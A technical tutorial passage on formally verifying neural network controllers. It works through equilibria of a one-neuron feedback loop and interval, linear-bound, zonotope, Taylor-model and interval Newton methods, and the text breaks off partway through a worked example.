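# Formal verification of neural network controllers and their equilibria

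## Feedback loops, equilibria and the kinds of guarantee

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. At each moment it receives measurements of the system's state and outputs a control input, such as a voltage or a thrust. Engineers train these networks, often by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator, scored by a reward) or by imitation of a slower optimal controller. Formal verification means proving, by rigorous computation, that the network and the system together behave as specified from every starting state in a given set. Testing covers only the starting states that someone tried. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, name autonomous driving, robotics and power systems as areas where good test results are not enough.

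Much of the subject concerns equilibria, the states at which the controlled system stays put. A designer wants an equilibrium at a particular state, such as a drone hovering over its mark or a pendulum balanced upright. Training does not guarantee that this state is an equilibrium, or that it is the only one.

### Plant, controller and closed loop

The plant is the physical system being controlled. Its model is an equation for how the state x, a list of numbers such as positions and velocities, changes under a control input u. In continuous time, the equation gives the rate of change, x' = F(x, u). The controller is a function π that maps the measured state to an input, u = π(x). The plant and controller together form the closed loop. Substituting π(x) for u gives an equation with no free input, x' = f(x), where f(x) = F(x, π(x)). An equilibrium is a state at which f(x) = 0.

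In discrete time, the closed loop is a map g from each state to the next, and an equilibrium is a fixed point of g, a state where g(x) = x. Simulators turn continuous-time loops into discrete-time ones. The simplest method, Euler's, uses g(x) = x + h f(x) with a time step h. The fixed points of this g are exactly the zeros of f, whatever the time step.

Each layer of the controller's network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, called biases. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear activation function to each resulting number. Two activation functions are common in the literature. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and equal to z for positive z, with a kink at zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (e^z − e^−z)/(e^z + e^−z), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 without reaching either.

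### One neuron, three equilibria

The plant x' = x + u has a single number as its state. With no input, any displacement from 0 grows exponentially. The same kind of instability occurs in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields. A vertically stretched plasma drifts up or down exponentially fast unless coils push it back, and the power supply limits how hard they can push. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a trained controller on such a plasma in more than ten discharges.

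Now let the controller be a single tanh neuron, u = −2 tanh(x). The closed loop is x' = x − 2 tanh(x). Its equilibria are the three solutions of x = 2 tanh(x), which are 0 and about ±1.915.

Near 0, tanh(x) almost equals x, so the loop behaves like x' = −x and the state decays to 0. Farther out, the neuron saturates, so its output stays below 2 in magnitude while the plant's own push away from 0 keeps growing with x. The two balance at x = 1.915. A state that starts just below this value decays to 0, but one that starts above it grows without limit, so the controller fails when the state starts at 2.

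The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines an equilibrium as stable if trajectories that start close to it remain close, and asymptotically stable if their distance from it also goes to zero. With one state variable, the slope of f at an equilibrium usually determines its stability. The slope is −1 at 0, which is asymptotically stable, and about +0.83 at ±1.915, which are unstable. The region of attraction of 0, meaning the set of starts that converge to it, is the open interval between the two unstable equilibria, so the controller can't bring the state to 0 from either of them or from beyond them.

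A loop can also fail to settle while staying bounded. On a periodic orbit, the state repeats the same cycle of values forever. No state on the cycle is an equilibrium, so solving g(x) = x does not find it. The continuous one-neuron loop has no such orbit, because its single variable would have to return through values at which f pushes it the other way. But when the loop is simulated by Euler's method with a very long step, h = 3, the state ends up alternating between about 0.79 and −0.79. The three equilibria have not moved, but 0 no longer attracts nearby states.

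Periodic orbits also occur at sensible step sizes. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) examined a published controller, a short formula rather than a network, designed to hold a simulated pendulum upright. Its average score was −150 (0 is perfect) in the simulator it was tuned for. Under Euler's method with the same step, the average fell to −703, and they proved that the feedback loop then has a periodic orbit that stays away from the upright position. They also proved the existence of periodic orbits for a deep network balancing a pole on a cart, though these lie much nearer the target.

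### Why the equilibrium need not sit at the target

Adding a bias of 0.1 to the one-neuron controller, so that u = −2 tanh(x) + 0.1, moves the middle equilibrium from 0 to about 0.1007 and the outer pair to about −2.03 and 1.79. The controller therefore stabilizes a smaller range of states on the right. The middle equilibrium is still stable, but the state now converges there instead of to the intended 0.

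Training adjusts the biases along with the weights, and the usual training objectives do not force the network to output the value that holds the plant still at the target. Within a region where no ReLU switches, a ReLU network is a linear function of the state plus a constant. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) gives conditions for stability at the intended equilibrium, including that this constant is zero, and notes that a network controller does not in general meet them.

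In *Learning the optimal state-feedback via supervised imitation learning*, Tailor and Izzo (2019) trained networks to imitate 200,000 optimal trajectories of a two-dimensional quadcopter model with five state variables. All the trajectories end at one target. For each of the ten networks with a reported equilibrium, the quadcopter came to rest between 0.0023 and 0.1058 metres from the target. Tailor and Izzo suspect that the training data caused this error, because at the target the solver had merely continued the controls of the preceding manoeuvre, so the examples there gave conflicting values for the thrust. Fitting the data more closely did not reliably bring the equilibrium closer to the target. Among the networks trained for low control effort, one with four hidden layers had a slightly lower test error than one with three (0.0067 against 0.0070), but its equilibrium was more than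 twice as far from the target.

Reinforcement learning produces the same fault. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) reports that rewards based on squared error can leave a notable steady-state error, which is a lasting gap between the resting state and the target. A squared penalty is nearly flat around zero, so it barely penalizes a small offset. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) describes a worse case. If the loop's only equilibrium lies away from the goal, a trained controller may still reach the goal within the length of a training run, then drift away.

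The classical remedy is to accumulate the error over time and feed the running total back into the controller, so that the loop cannot settle while an error remains. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) builds such an integrator into reinforcement learning. But in the flight tests of *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), several measures, including integrators, failed to eliminate an offset that had not appeared consistently in simulation. Estimating the offset and shifting the commanded value to match did compensate for it.

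Research on stability tends to assume an equilibrium rather than check for one. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) assumes that the closed loop has an equilibrium at the origin. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) assumes that one exists somewhere in the region of interest, and *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies convergence to the origin. The assumption is harmless if the designer has built it in, for instance by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the input that holds the plant there. Otherwise somebody has to check it, because a theorem whose premise fails by 0.1007 does not apply. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) is more careful than most. Its main theorems concern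 a bias-free loop at the origin, but it notes that practical controllers often use biases and adds a certificate for an arbitrary equilibrium. That equilibrium must still be found separately before the certificate can be used.

### Five claims that need separate proofs

To call a controller "verified" can mean at least five things, and a proof of one is rarely a proof of another.

One kind of guarantee is that an inequality holds at every point of a region. For the unbiased one-neuron loop, an example is the claim that the state moves towards 0 from every non-zero start between −1.95 and 1.95. The claim fails in two slivers, from 1.915 to 1.95 and from −1.95 to −1.915, but a hundred random test points miss both about one time in six. The claim is true between −1.9 and 1.9. The proof is that tanh(x)/x shrinks as x moves away from 0 and is still 0.503 at 1.9, so 2 tanh(x) is larger in size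 than x at every non-zero point in that range.

Even a proved inequality may not establish the property people want. Detailleur and colleagues give the example of the loop g(x) = 2x, in which the state doubles at every step, and the function V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5. From every non-zero start between −1/2 and 1/2, V decreases at the next step. Stability proofs require this kind of decrease from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the loop settles. But 0 is unstable, and V decreases because it has a peak at 0 and the state is moving away from it.

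Proving that an equilibrium exists is different from proving an inequality. A simulation that settles at 0.1007 shows that f is very small there, but not that f is exactly zero anywhere. For example, the loop x' = x² + 10⁻¹² has no equilibrium, but it takes about three million units of time to move from −1 to 1, and in any ordinary simulation it would appear to stop near 0. For the biased one-neuron loop, existence is easy to prove. The function f is continuous, positive at 0.10 and negative at 0.11, so it must be zero somewhere in between.

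That argument doesn't show how many zeros lie in between. There is only one here because the slope of f, 1 − 2/cosh²(x), is negative wherever |x| < 0.88, so f decreases across that interval and can cross zero only once. Simulation is poor evidence of uniqueness. Tailor and Izzo found that each quadcopter loop settled at the same point wherever it started, which suggests that no second stable equilibrium attracts a sizeable share of the starts. But an unstable equilibrium would be hard to detect in such runs, because almost every trajectory moves away from it.

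A claim that a list of equilibria is complete requires a proof that the rest of the region contains none. In the unbiased loop, no equilibrium lies at or beyond ±2, because the magnitude of 2 tanh(x) is always less than 2. Between 0.88 and 2 the slope of f is positive, so f crosses zero at most once there, and it does so at 1.915. The left side mirrors the right, so with the single zero in the middle, the loop has exactly three equilibria on the real line. Unintended equilibria can be unavoidable. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Systems with Multiple Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2026), which deals with learned models of physical systems rather than controllers, proves that a model with two or more lowest-energy equilibria must also have one that is not an energy minimum, much as two valleys have a pass between them.

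The owner of a controller usually wants convergence, which a complete list of equilibria does not guarantee, because even a sole equilibrium can repel every state near it. Simulations stop after a finite time, so they can make a diverging state look settled or a converging one look like a failure. The unbiased loop, started at 1.92, moves only to about 1.93 in one unit of time, but by time 10 it has passed 20. Cyranka and colleagues show a pendulum run that scored very poorly over an episode of 12.5 units of simulated time but had almost settled at the target by 17.8. In the one-neuron loop, f is negative everywhere between 0 and 1.915, which proves convergence to 0, because a state that starts there keeps decreasing and has no other equilibrium to stop at. This argument fails with more state variables, because a trajectory can circle an equilibrium without ever reaching it.

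### Sound verifiers and the answer "unknown"

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a claim. It is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved. A certificate from an unsound verifier does not guarantee that the claim is true, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returns "unknown" for every claim is sound. A complete verifier also proves or disproves every claim in its scope, given enough time.

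The verifier that Li and colleagues describe, alpha-beta-CROWN, returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It first searches for a counterexample and returns "falsified" if it finds one. Otherwise it computes a guaranteed bound on the expression over a box, which is a product of intervals, one for each coordinate. A bound with the right sign proves the claim. Such bounds are conservative, so they can fail to prove a true claim, and a verifier that stopped at this point would be incomplete. Alpha-beta-CROWN then splits the box and bounds each part separately. Li and colleagues call this stage complete, but in practice it runs on a budget. If the budget runs out, the verifier returns "unknown", which means it has neither proved nor disproved the claim.

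Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that deciding whether a closed loop is asymptotically stable is in general NP-hard, even when the network has a single neuron. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, so a verifier can exhaust its computing budget before it reaches an answer.

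The one-neuron loop shows how an "unknown" arises. It is true that x − 2 tanh(x) is negative between 1 and 1.9, but a crude bound that combines the largest x with the smallest tanh(x) gives 1.9 − 1.52 = 0.38, which is positive and so proves nothing. If the interval is cut at 1.5, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.85, the bound succeeds on all five pieces. The pieces have to get smaller towards 1.9 because the expression gets closer to zero. No amount of cutting would help at the equilibrium, 1.915, where the expression equals zero.

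## Enclosing everything a network can output

The proofs about the one-neuron loop used facts about tanh that are visible from its graph. A controller with hundreds of neurons can't be graphed this way, so verifiers compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain every value the function takes on a given box. If an enclosure of f on a box excludes zero, the box contains no equilibrium. A loose enclosure may contain zero even when f is never zero on the box, so most of the effort goes into making enclosures tight.

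### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces numbers with intervals. Its four operations are:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- [a, b] ÷ [c, d] = [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], allowed only if [c, d] does not contain 0

An increasing function such as tanh or ReLU maps [a, b] to the interval between its values at a and b. For a function that rises and falls, such as sine, the output interval must also include the function's values at any peaks and troughs inside [a, b].

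All these rules have the inclusion property: if the inputs lie in the given intervals, the true result lies in the computed one. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, state the theorem that makes this useful, which is that chaining such rules preserves inclusion. The argument is short. If x lies in X, the value after the first step lies in the first computed interval. That interval is the input to the second rule, so the value after the second step lies in the second interval, and so on to the end of the formula. (On a computer, each lower end must also round down and each upper end up, which their toolbox did not yet do.)

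For a whole layer, a box is easier to describe by its centre c and its radius r, a vector holding half the width of each side. If the layer has weight matrix W and biases b, the new centre is Wc + b. The new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value, because each input can deviate from the centre in whichever direction makes its weighted term add to the total. Each output reaches its bound at some corner of the box, so the rule is exact for each output taken alone. The activation function then acts on the two ends of each interval. Repeating this layer by layer is called interval bound propagation, and it takes little more computation than evaluating the network twice.

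### The dependency problem

Interval arithmetic can badly overestimate a function's range even when each step is exact. For example, the right-hand side of the one-neuron loop is f(x) = x − 2 tanh(x). On [1.8, 2.0], 2 tanh(x) runs from 1.894 to 1.928, so the subtraction rule gives [1.8 − 1.928, 2.0 − 1.894], or about [−0.128, 0.106]. Because f increases on this interval, its true range is [f(1.8), f(2.0)], or about [−0.094, 0.072]. The computed lower end is too low because it uses x = 1.8 in the first term and x = 2.0 in the second, although both terms share the same x.

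This overestimation is called the dependency problem. Interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a variable as if they could vary independently, so the amount of overestimation depends on how one writes the formula. For x in [−1, 1], Harapanahalli and colleagues get the exact range [0, 4] from (x + 1)², but [−1, 4] from the expanded form x² + 2x + 1.

In a closed loop, the state x enters the plant directly and again through the controller. A verifier that bounds the network's output and then lets u range freely over that interval discards the relation between u and x. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) point out in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* that this amounts to treating the controller as an adversary. The analysis therefore misses the stabilizing effect of a controller that pushes back harder as the state moves away from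 equilibrium.

### The wrapping effect

A second source of error appears when a computation re-encloses a set in a box at every step. When the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has a half-width of √2 and twice the square's area. Rotating that box by 45 degrees and enclosing it again increases the half-width to 2. After eight such turns, the original square is back where it started, but the box has a half-width of 16 and 256 times the square's area.

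Each box in this sequence is the tightest possible for the set it encloses. The boxes grow because every later step treats their empty corners as if they held real states. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and smaller steps make it worse. A full turn in 360 steps of one degree inflates the half-width to about 480. An oscillating plant rotates its state in much the same way, so iterating boxes through a closed loop can produce a useless enclosure even when the true set of states is shrinking.

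### Linear bounds

Both problems are less severe if the verifier tracks how each quantity depends on the input. For each output, linear bound propagation computes two linear functions of the input, one that stays below the output everywhere on the box and one that stays above it. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the widely used version of this method. CROWN first bounds each nonlinear operation above and below with straight lines (or planes), which together are called a linear relaxation.

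A ReLU whose input z lies between l and u needs no relaxation if l ≥ 0, where its output is z, or if u ≤ 0, where its output is 0. Otherwise the kink lies inside the interval, and the neuron is called unstable. Its upper bound is the line joining the two ends of the graph, u(z − l)/(u − l). Its lower bound is the line αz, for any α from 0 to 1.

The graph of tanh curves upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. On a positive interval, the lower line is the chord between the ends and the upper line is a tangent at any point in between. On a negative interval, the chord is the upper line and the tangent is the lower. If the interval contains 0, the upper line passes through the left end of the graph and touches the curve at a point to the right of 0, which the program finds by bisection. If that point lies beyond the interval, the program uses the chord instead. The lower line is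 constructed in the same way, but starts from the right end and touches the curve to the left of 0.

Plant models often contain products of two varying quantities. For x in [l₁, u₁] and y in [l₂, u₂], both x − l₁ and y − l₂ are non-negative, so their product is too. Multiplying out gives

xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂,

which is linear in x and y. The other three pairings of the ends give one more lower bound and two upper bounds. Together they form the McCormick envelope.

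The second ingredient is backward substitution. To find a lower bound on an output y, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Write y as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, plus a constant. This is exact.
2. Replace each hidden value with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs, and it is never above y.
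3. Write those inputs as weighted sums of the previous layer's values, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's own inputs remain, as a·x + k.
5. Minimize a·x + k over the box by setting each input to its lower end if its coefficient in a is positive and to its upper end if it is negative.

Swapping the lines in step 2 gives the upper bound. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) note in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that the method reduces to interval bound propagation if every relaxation uses horizontal lines.

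The gain comes from collecting terms in step 3. The same input can contribute through several neurons with opposite signs, and these contributions cancel before the input's bounds are substituted. For example, on [1.8, 2.0], with the tangent taken at 1.9, the lower bound on x − 2 tanh(x) becomes 0.829x − 1.587, where x appears only once. The resulting enclosure is about [−0.095, 0.072], and the true range is [−0.094, 0.072].

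Bounding the output with these relaxations first requires the interval [l, u] for every hidden neuron. The tightest approach runs the whole procedure on each hidden neuron in turn, as if it were the output. A faster one uses plain intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds only at the end. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, built both into auto_LiRPA, a library that extends the method from layered networks to any computation graph. The graph has a node for each elementary operation and an arrow wherever one operation uses another's result. The program works back from the output and processes a node only after every node that uses its value has passed its coefficients back. The plant's equations fit into the same graph as the network, so the procedure can treat the closed loop as a single function.

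### A network worked by hand

Consider a controller with two inputs, each in [−1, 1], and two ReLU neurons:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂, y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂).

With intervals, z₁ and z₂ each have centre 0 and radius 2 + 1 = 3. Each ReLU output lies in [0, 3], so y lies in [−3, 3].

This interval is twice as wide as the true range, [−1.5, 1.5]. The lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 cut the square into pieces on which y is linear, so we can find the true range by evaluating y at the corners of those pieces. y could equal the interval's lower bound of −3 only if the second neuron were at 3 while the first was at 0, but z₂ reaches 3 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where z₁ is also 3.

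For linear bounds, both neurons are unstable on [−3, 3]. The upper line is z/2 + 1.5, and the lower line is αz. In y the first neuron has a positive weight and takes its lower line, while the second has a negative weight and takes its upper line:

y ≥ αz₁ − z₂/2 − 1.5 = (2α − 0.5)x₁ + (α − 1)x₂ − 1.5.

With α = 1/2, this is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1.5, whose minimum over the box is −2.5. Exchanging x₁ and x₂ flips the sign of y, so the upper bound is 2.5.

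| Method | Enclosure of y | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−3, 3] | 6 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [−3, 3] | 6 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1/2 | [−2.5, 2.5] | 5 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1/4 | [−2.25, 2.25] | 4.5 |
| True range | [−1.5, 1.5] | 3 |

The choice of α affects how tight the output bounds are. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the ReLU and its lower line. On their image classifiers, this rule certified perturbations up to 26% larger than those certified by an earlier method that kept the two lines parallel. In the two-neuron network, the same rule picks α = 1 and gives a bound no tighter than intervals do, because minimizing the area at each neuron does not always give the tightest bound at the output.

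### The alpha refinement and branch and bound

Optimizing the slopes for the output itself can tighten the bound. Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can adjust all the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any point with a sound result. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies this alpha refinement inside a verifier. In the example, the best slope is 1/4, which makes the coefficient of x₁ zero and gives a bound of −2.25.

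With the hidden neurons' intervals held fixed, the best slopes give the tightest bound this relaxation allows. Linear programming, a slower method that minimizes the output subject to all the relaxation's inequalities at once, gives the same bound. Xu and colleagues' method can sometimes give a tighter one because it also adjusts the slopes to tighten the hidden neurons' intervals.

Raising the lower bound from −2.25 to the true minimum of −1.5 requires splitting the region into smaller boxes. When its first bound is inconclusive, alpha-beta-CROWN splits the region repeatedly, a method called branch and bound. The lowest bound among the boxes holds for the whole region. Smaller boxes have tighter relaxations, and on many of them a ReLU is no longer unstable and needs no relaxation.

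The verifier has to choose which input to split. Li and colleagues describe two rules in alpha-beta-CROWN. One halves the longest side. The other uses the linear lower bound a·x + k and halves the side with the largest product of |aᵢ| and side length, since that input lowers the bound the most. They usually prefer the second rule but warn that it does not always improve the bound more. In the small network, for example, the lower bound at α = 1/4 is −0.75x₂ − 1.5, so the second rule selects x₂. Halving x₂ and optimizing the slopes again raises the bound to −1.875, but halving x₁ would have raised it to −1.8.

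Splitting inputs works well for a controller with a handful of state variables, but Xu and colleagues note that it becomes ineffective for networks that read images, which have thousands of inputs. Verifiers for those networks split neurons instead. Each split separates the inputs for which a neuron's pre-activation z is at least 0 from the rest. On each piece, that neuron's ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so the splitting must end, although N unstable neurons can produce up to 2^N pieces. A tanh neuron never becomes linear, however often it is split, so halving inputs remains the natural choice for smooth controllers.

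The choice of neuron also matters. Suppose the verifier splits the second neuron of the example. Where z₂ < 0, the output is ReLU(z₁), which is at least 0. Where z₂ ≥ 0, the output is at least z₁/2 − z₂ = −1.5x₂, which is at least −1.5, so this single split gives the exact minimum. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of picking the neuron. BaBSR estimates, with little computation, how much each split would improve the bound and picks the best. Filtered smart branching computes the bounds that would result from splitting each of BaBSR's top few candidates, then chooses among them.

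### The beta refinement

Splitting the first neuron instead exposes a weakness in plain bound propagation. On the piece where z₁ ≥ 0, the lower bound becomes z₁ − z₂/2 − 1.5 = 1.5x₁ − 1.5. Its minimum over the whole box is −3, which is worse than before the split. The minimum lies at x₁ = −1, where z₁ is never positive, so inputs outside the piece are loosening the bound. Step 5 minimizes over a box and cannot exclude them.

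The beta refinement of Wang and colleagues puts the condition into the formula. On a piece where z₁ ≥ 0, subtracting βz₁ for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the bound, so it stays valid there, but the subtraction raises the bound at inputs where z₁ is negative. With β = 3/4, the expression becomes −0.75x₂ − 1.5, and its minimum over the box rises from −3 to −2.25. β is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard way in optimization to replace a constraint with a penalty term. As with α, any permitted value gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent is used to find a good one.

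The condition z₁ ≥ 0 also shrinks the interval for z₂ from [−3, 3] to [−1.5, 3]. Recomputing the second neuron's bounds in this way on both pieces raises the overall bound to −2. Wang and colleagues get a similar improvement by optimizing the hidden neurons' intervals together with the output bound.

After several splits, a piece may combine conditions that no input satisfies. Xu and colleagues showed that bound propagation that ignores these conditions can fail to detect the contradiction, so the verifier splits every neuron and still cannot finish the proof. They used linear programming to check such pieces. The beta multipliers also address this problem, because they can often raise the bound on a contradictory piece until the verifier discards it. Dropping most of the linear programming saves time because bound propagation runs on thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.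 Wang and colleagues report speedups of up to a thousandfold over branch and bound with linear programming, measured on image classifiers rather than closed loops.

### Zonotopes and Taylor models

Linear bounds describe each output separately. A verifier that follows a set of states through many time steps also needs to track the set's shape, but a box keeps only the range of each coordinate and loses the relations between coordinates.

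A zonotope keeps the linear relations. It is the set of points c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₘgₘ, where c is the centre, the vectors gᵢ are generators, and each εᵢ ranges independently over [−1, 1]. The square is the zonotope with centre 0 and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). Applying a linear map to the centre and each generator gives the exact image of the zonotope. Eight rotations by 45 degrees therefore return the square to itself, whereas the boxes grew to a half-width of 16.

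A nonlinear operation needs an approximation. For an unstable ReLU on [−3, 3], the output lies within 0.75 of z/2 + 0.75, so the zonotope records z/2 + 0.75 + 0.75ε with a new ε for the error. In the two-neuron network, where x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, the output becomes

y = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.75ε₃ − 0.75ε₄.

Adding the absolute values of the coefficients gives [−2.5, 2.5], the same as linear bounds with α = 1/2. The shared symbols ε₁ and ε₂ let the two neurons' dependence on the input partly cancel. But each unstable neuron adds a generator, and over a long run the program has to merge generators, which brings back some of the overestimation.

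Zonotopes have flat sides, so they lose curvature. For example, the points (x, x²) for x in [−1, 1] form a parabola. The closest linear approximation of x² on that interval is the constant 0.5, with a maximum error of 0.5, so the zonotope is just the box [−1, 1] × [0, 1]. A Taylor model keeps the curve because it consists of a polynomial in the initial variables plus an interval, the remainder, that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. Here the polynomials are x and x², and the remainder is zero.

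For x − 2 tanh(x) on [1.8, 2.0], write t = x − 1.9. The second-order Taylor model is

−0.0125 + 0.8288t + 0.1637t², with a remainder within ±0.00012.

The remainder comes from a bound on the third derivative, whose absolute value is at most 0.70 on the interval. The enclosure is wider than the true range by about 0.0004, compared with 0.069 for interval arithmetic. For later operations, the program adds or multiplies the polynomials and enlarges the remainder to cover any terms above a chosen degree.

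This precision requires more computation, since the number of polynomial terms rises quickly with the number of variables. Jafarpour and colleagues write that methods that compose approximations of the plant and the controller, such as the tools POLAR and JuliaReach, capture how the two interact but are often burdensome and hard to scale, though they were proposing a faster alternative based on boxes.

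### Enclosing the Jacobian

Many proofs about equilibria need bounds on the slopes of f as well as its values. With several state variables, the slopes form the Jacobian, the matrix of first partial derivatives. For a network with two hidden layers, the Jacobian is W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. The weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ are constant. The diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold the slope of the activation function at each neuron, which varies with the input.

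Li and colleagues enclose the Jacobian by extending the computation graph. Starting from the output, the program attaches a new node to each operation to compute its local derivative, then links these nodes according to the chain rule, just as training software does when it computes gradients. The extended graph is an ordinary graph that outputs the Jacobian, so the same relaxations and backward substitution can bound that output, with the McCormick envelope used for the products.

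In the one-neuron loop, the slope is f′(x) = 1 − 2(1 − t²), where t = tanh(x) is already computed in the graph. On [1.8, 2.0], t lies in [0.9468, 0.9640] and t² in [0.896, 0.929], so the slope lies in [0.793, 0.859]. For a ReLU, the local slope is 0 or 1, and an unstable neuron contributes the whole interval [0, 1]. The Jacobian of the two-neuron network therefore has its first entry in [−1, 2] and its second in [−2, 1]. These bounds are much less informative than the tanh bounds because they allow either sign for each entry.

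An enclosure of the slopes can in turn tighten the enclosure of the values. If c is the midpoint of an interval X, then f(x) lies in f(c) + f′(X)(X − c) for every x in X, by the mean value theorem. For the one-neuron loop, this centred form gives [−0.098, 0.073]. Jafarpour and colleagues cite the general result that, as boxes shrink, the excess width vanishes in proportion to the box's width for plain interval arithmetic and to the square of that width for the centred form. Halving the interval to [1.85, 1.95] reduces the excess width from 0.069 to 0.034 with plain intervals and from 0.0062 to 0.0016 with the centred form.

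On wide boxes, however, plain intervals can give tighter bounds than the centred form. Jafarpour and colleagues evaluated (x₁ + x₂)² with both variables in [−0.1, 0.1]. Plain intervals gave the exact range, [0, 0.04], while the centred form gave [−0.08, 0.08] and took over eight times as long. For x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ on the same box, a version of the centred form that expands around a corner instead of the midpoint found the exact range, [−0.18, 0.22], and plain intervals did not. Since the true values lie in every valid enclosure, a program can compute several and keep only their overlap.

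## Proving that exactly one equilibrium lies in a small region

Enclosing f on a box can rule out an equilibrium there, but proving that one exists takes a different kind of argument.

A numerical search is not enough either. Newton's method, the standard way to solve f(x) = 0, replaces f with its linear approximation at the current guess, solves that, and repeats. *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (2025) describes running it from one to ten million random starting points per network. Even so, it was hard to distinguish a true equilibrium from a slow point, where the state moves very slowly without stopping, or to tell whether two nearby answers were the same equilibrium. Newton-type tests can settle both questions by proving that a small region around a numerical answer holds exactly one equilibrium.

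### Two fixed-point theorems

By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map T that sends a box into itself has at least one fixed point. This is easy to see with one variable. If T sends [a, b] into itself, then T(a) ≥ a and T(b) ≤ b, so T(x) − x goes from non-negative to non-positive and must be zero somewhere. The proof for several variables is much harder, but a computer can still check the hypothesis by computing a set that contains all values of T on the box and confirming that this set lies inside the box. The theorem doesn't limit the number of fixed points. For example, the map T(x) = x sends every box into itself and fixes every point.

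Banach's theorem guarantees uniqueness but needs a stronger hypothesis. Suppose T also shrinks distances, meaning that for some fixed q < 1, the distance between T(x) and T(y) is at most q times the distance between x and y, for any x and y in the box. Then T has exactly one fixed point in the box. It cannot have two, because T would leave the distance between them unchanged.

### Rewriting the equilibrium problem

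In discrete time, the equilibria are the fixed points of the loop's own map g. But g cannot serve as T on a very small box around an unstable equilibrium, because it pushes nearby states away and so cannot map the box into itself.

The tests use a different map,

T(x) = x − A f(x),

where A is a constant matrix. (For a discrete-time loop, f(x) means g(x) − x.) If A is invertible, A f(x) is zero only where f(x) is zero, so the fixed points of T are exactly the equilibria.

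The Jacobian of T is I − A Df(x), where I is the identity matrix and Df(x) is the Jacobian of f. If A is close to the inverse of Df(x), this difference is close to zero and T shrinks distances strongly. A program computes A by inverting the Jacobian at the guess in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Errors in A do not invalidate the proof, because the test bounds I − A Df(x) for the computed A.

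The one-neuron loop x' = x − 2 tanh(x) has slope 0.829 at 1.9. The inverse is 1.207, and A = 1.2 is close enough. The slope of T at 1.9 is about 0.005, so T pulls nearby points together by a factor of nearly 200, although the loop itself drives them apart. The tests therefore work as well for unstable equilibria as for stable ones, and passing a test is no evidence of stability.

### Interval Newton

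Let X be a box, c a point in it (usually the centre), and J an interval matrix that encloses the Jacobian on X. The interval Newton test computes

N = c − J⁻¹ f(c),

where J⁻¹ is an enclosure of the inverses of all the matrices in J. It requires f to be continuously differentiable and every matrix in J to be invertible. Kapela and Zgliczyński, in *An Existence of Simple Choreographies for N-Body Problem*, list its conclusions:

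- X contains at most one equilibrium.
- Any equilibrium in X also lies in N.
- If N lies inside X, then X contains exactly one equilibrium.
- If N and X do not overlap, X contains none.

With one variable, the mean value theorem shows that any equilibrium x* in X satisfies x* = c − f(c)/s, where s is the slope of f at some point in X. Every such slope lies in J, so x* lies in N. If N fits inside X, f reaches zero within X even if its slope is the flattest in J.

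For the one-neuron loop on [1.8, 2.0], take c = 1.9. Then f(1.9) is about −0.01248, and the slope lies in [0.793, 0.859]. The test gives

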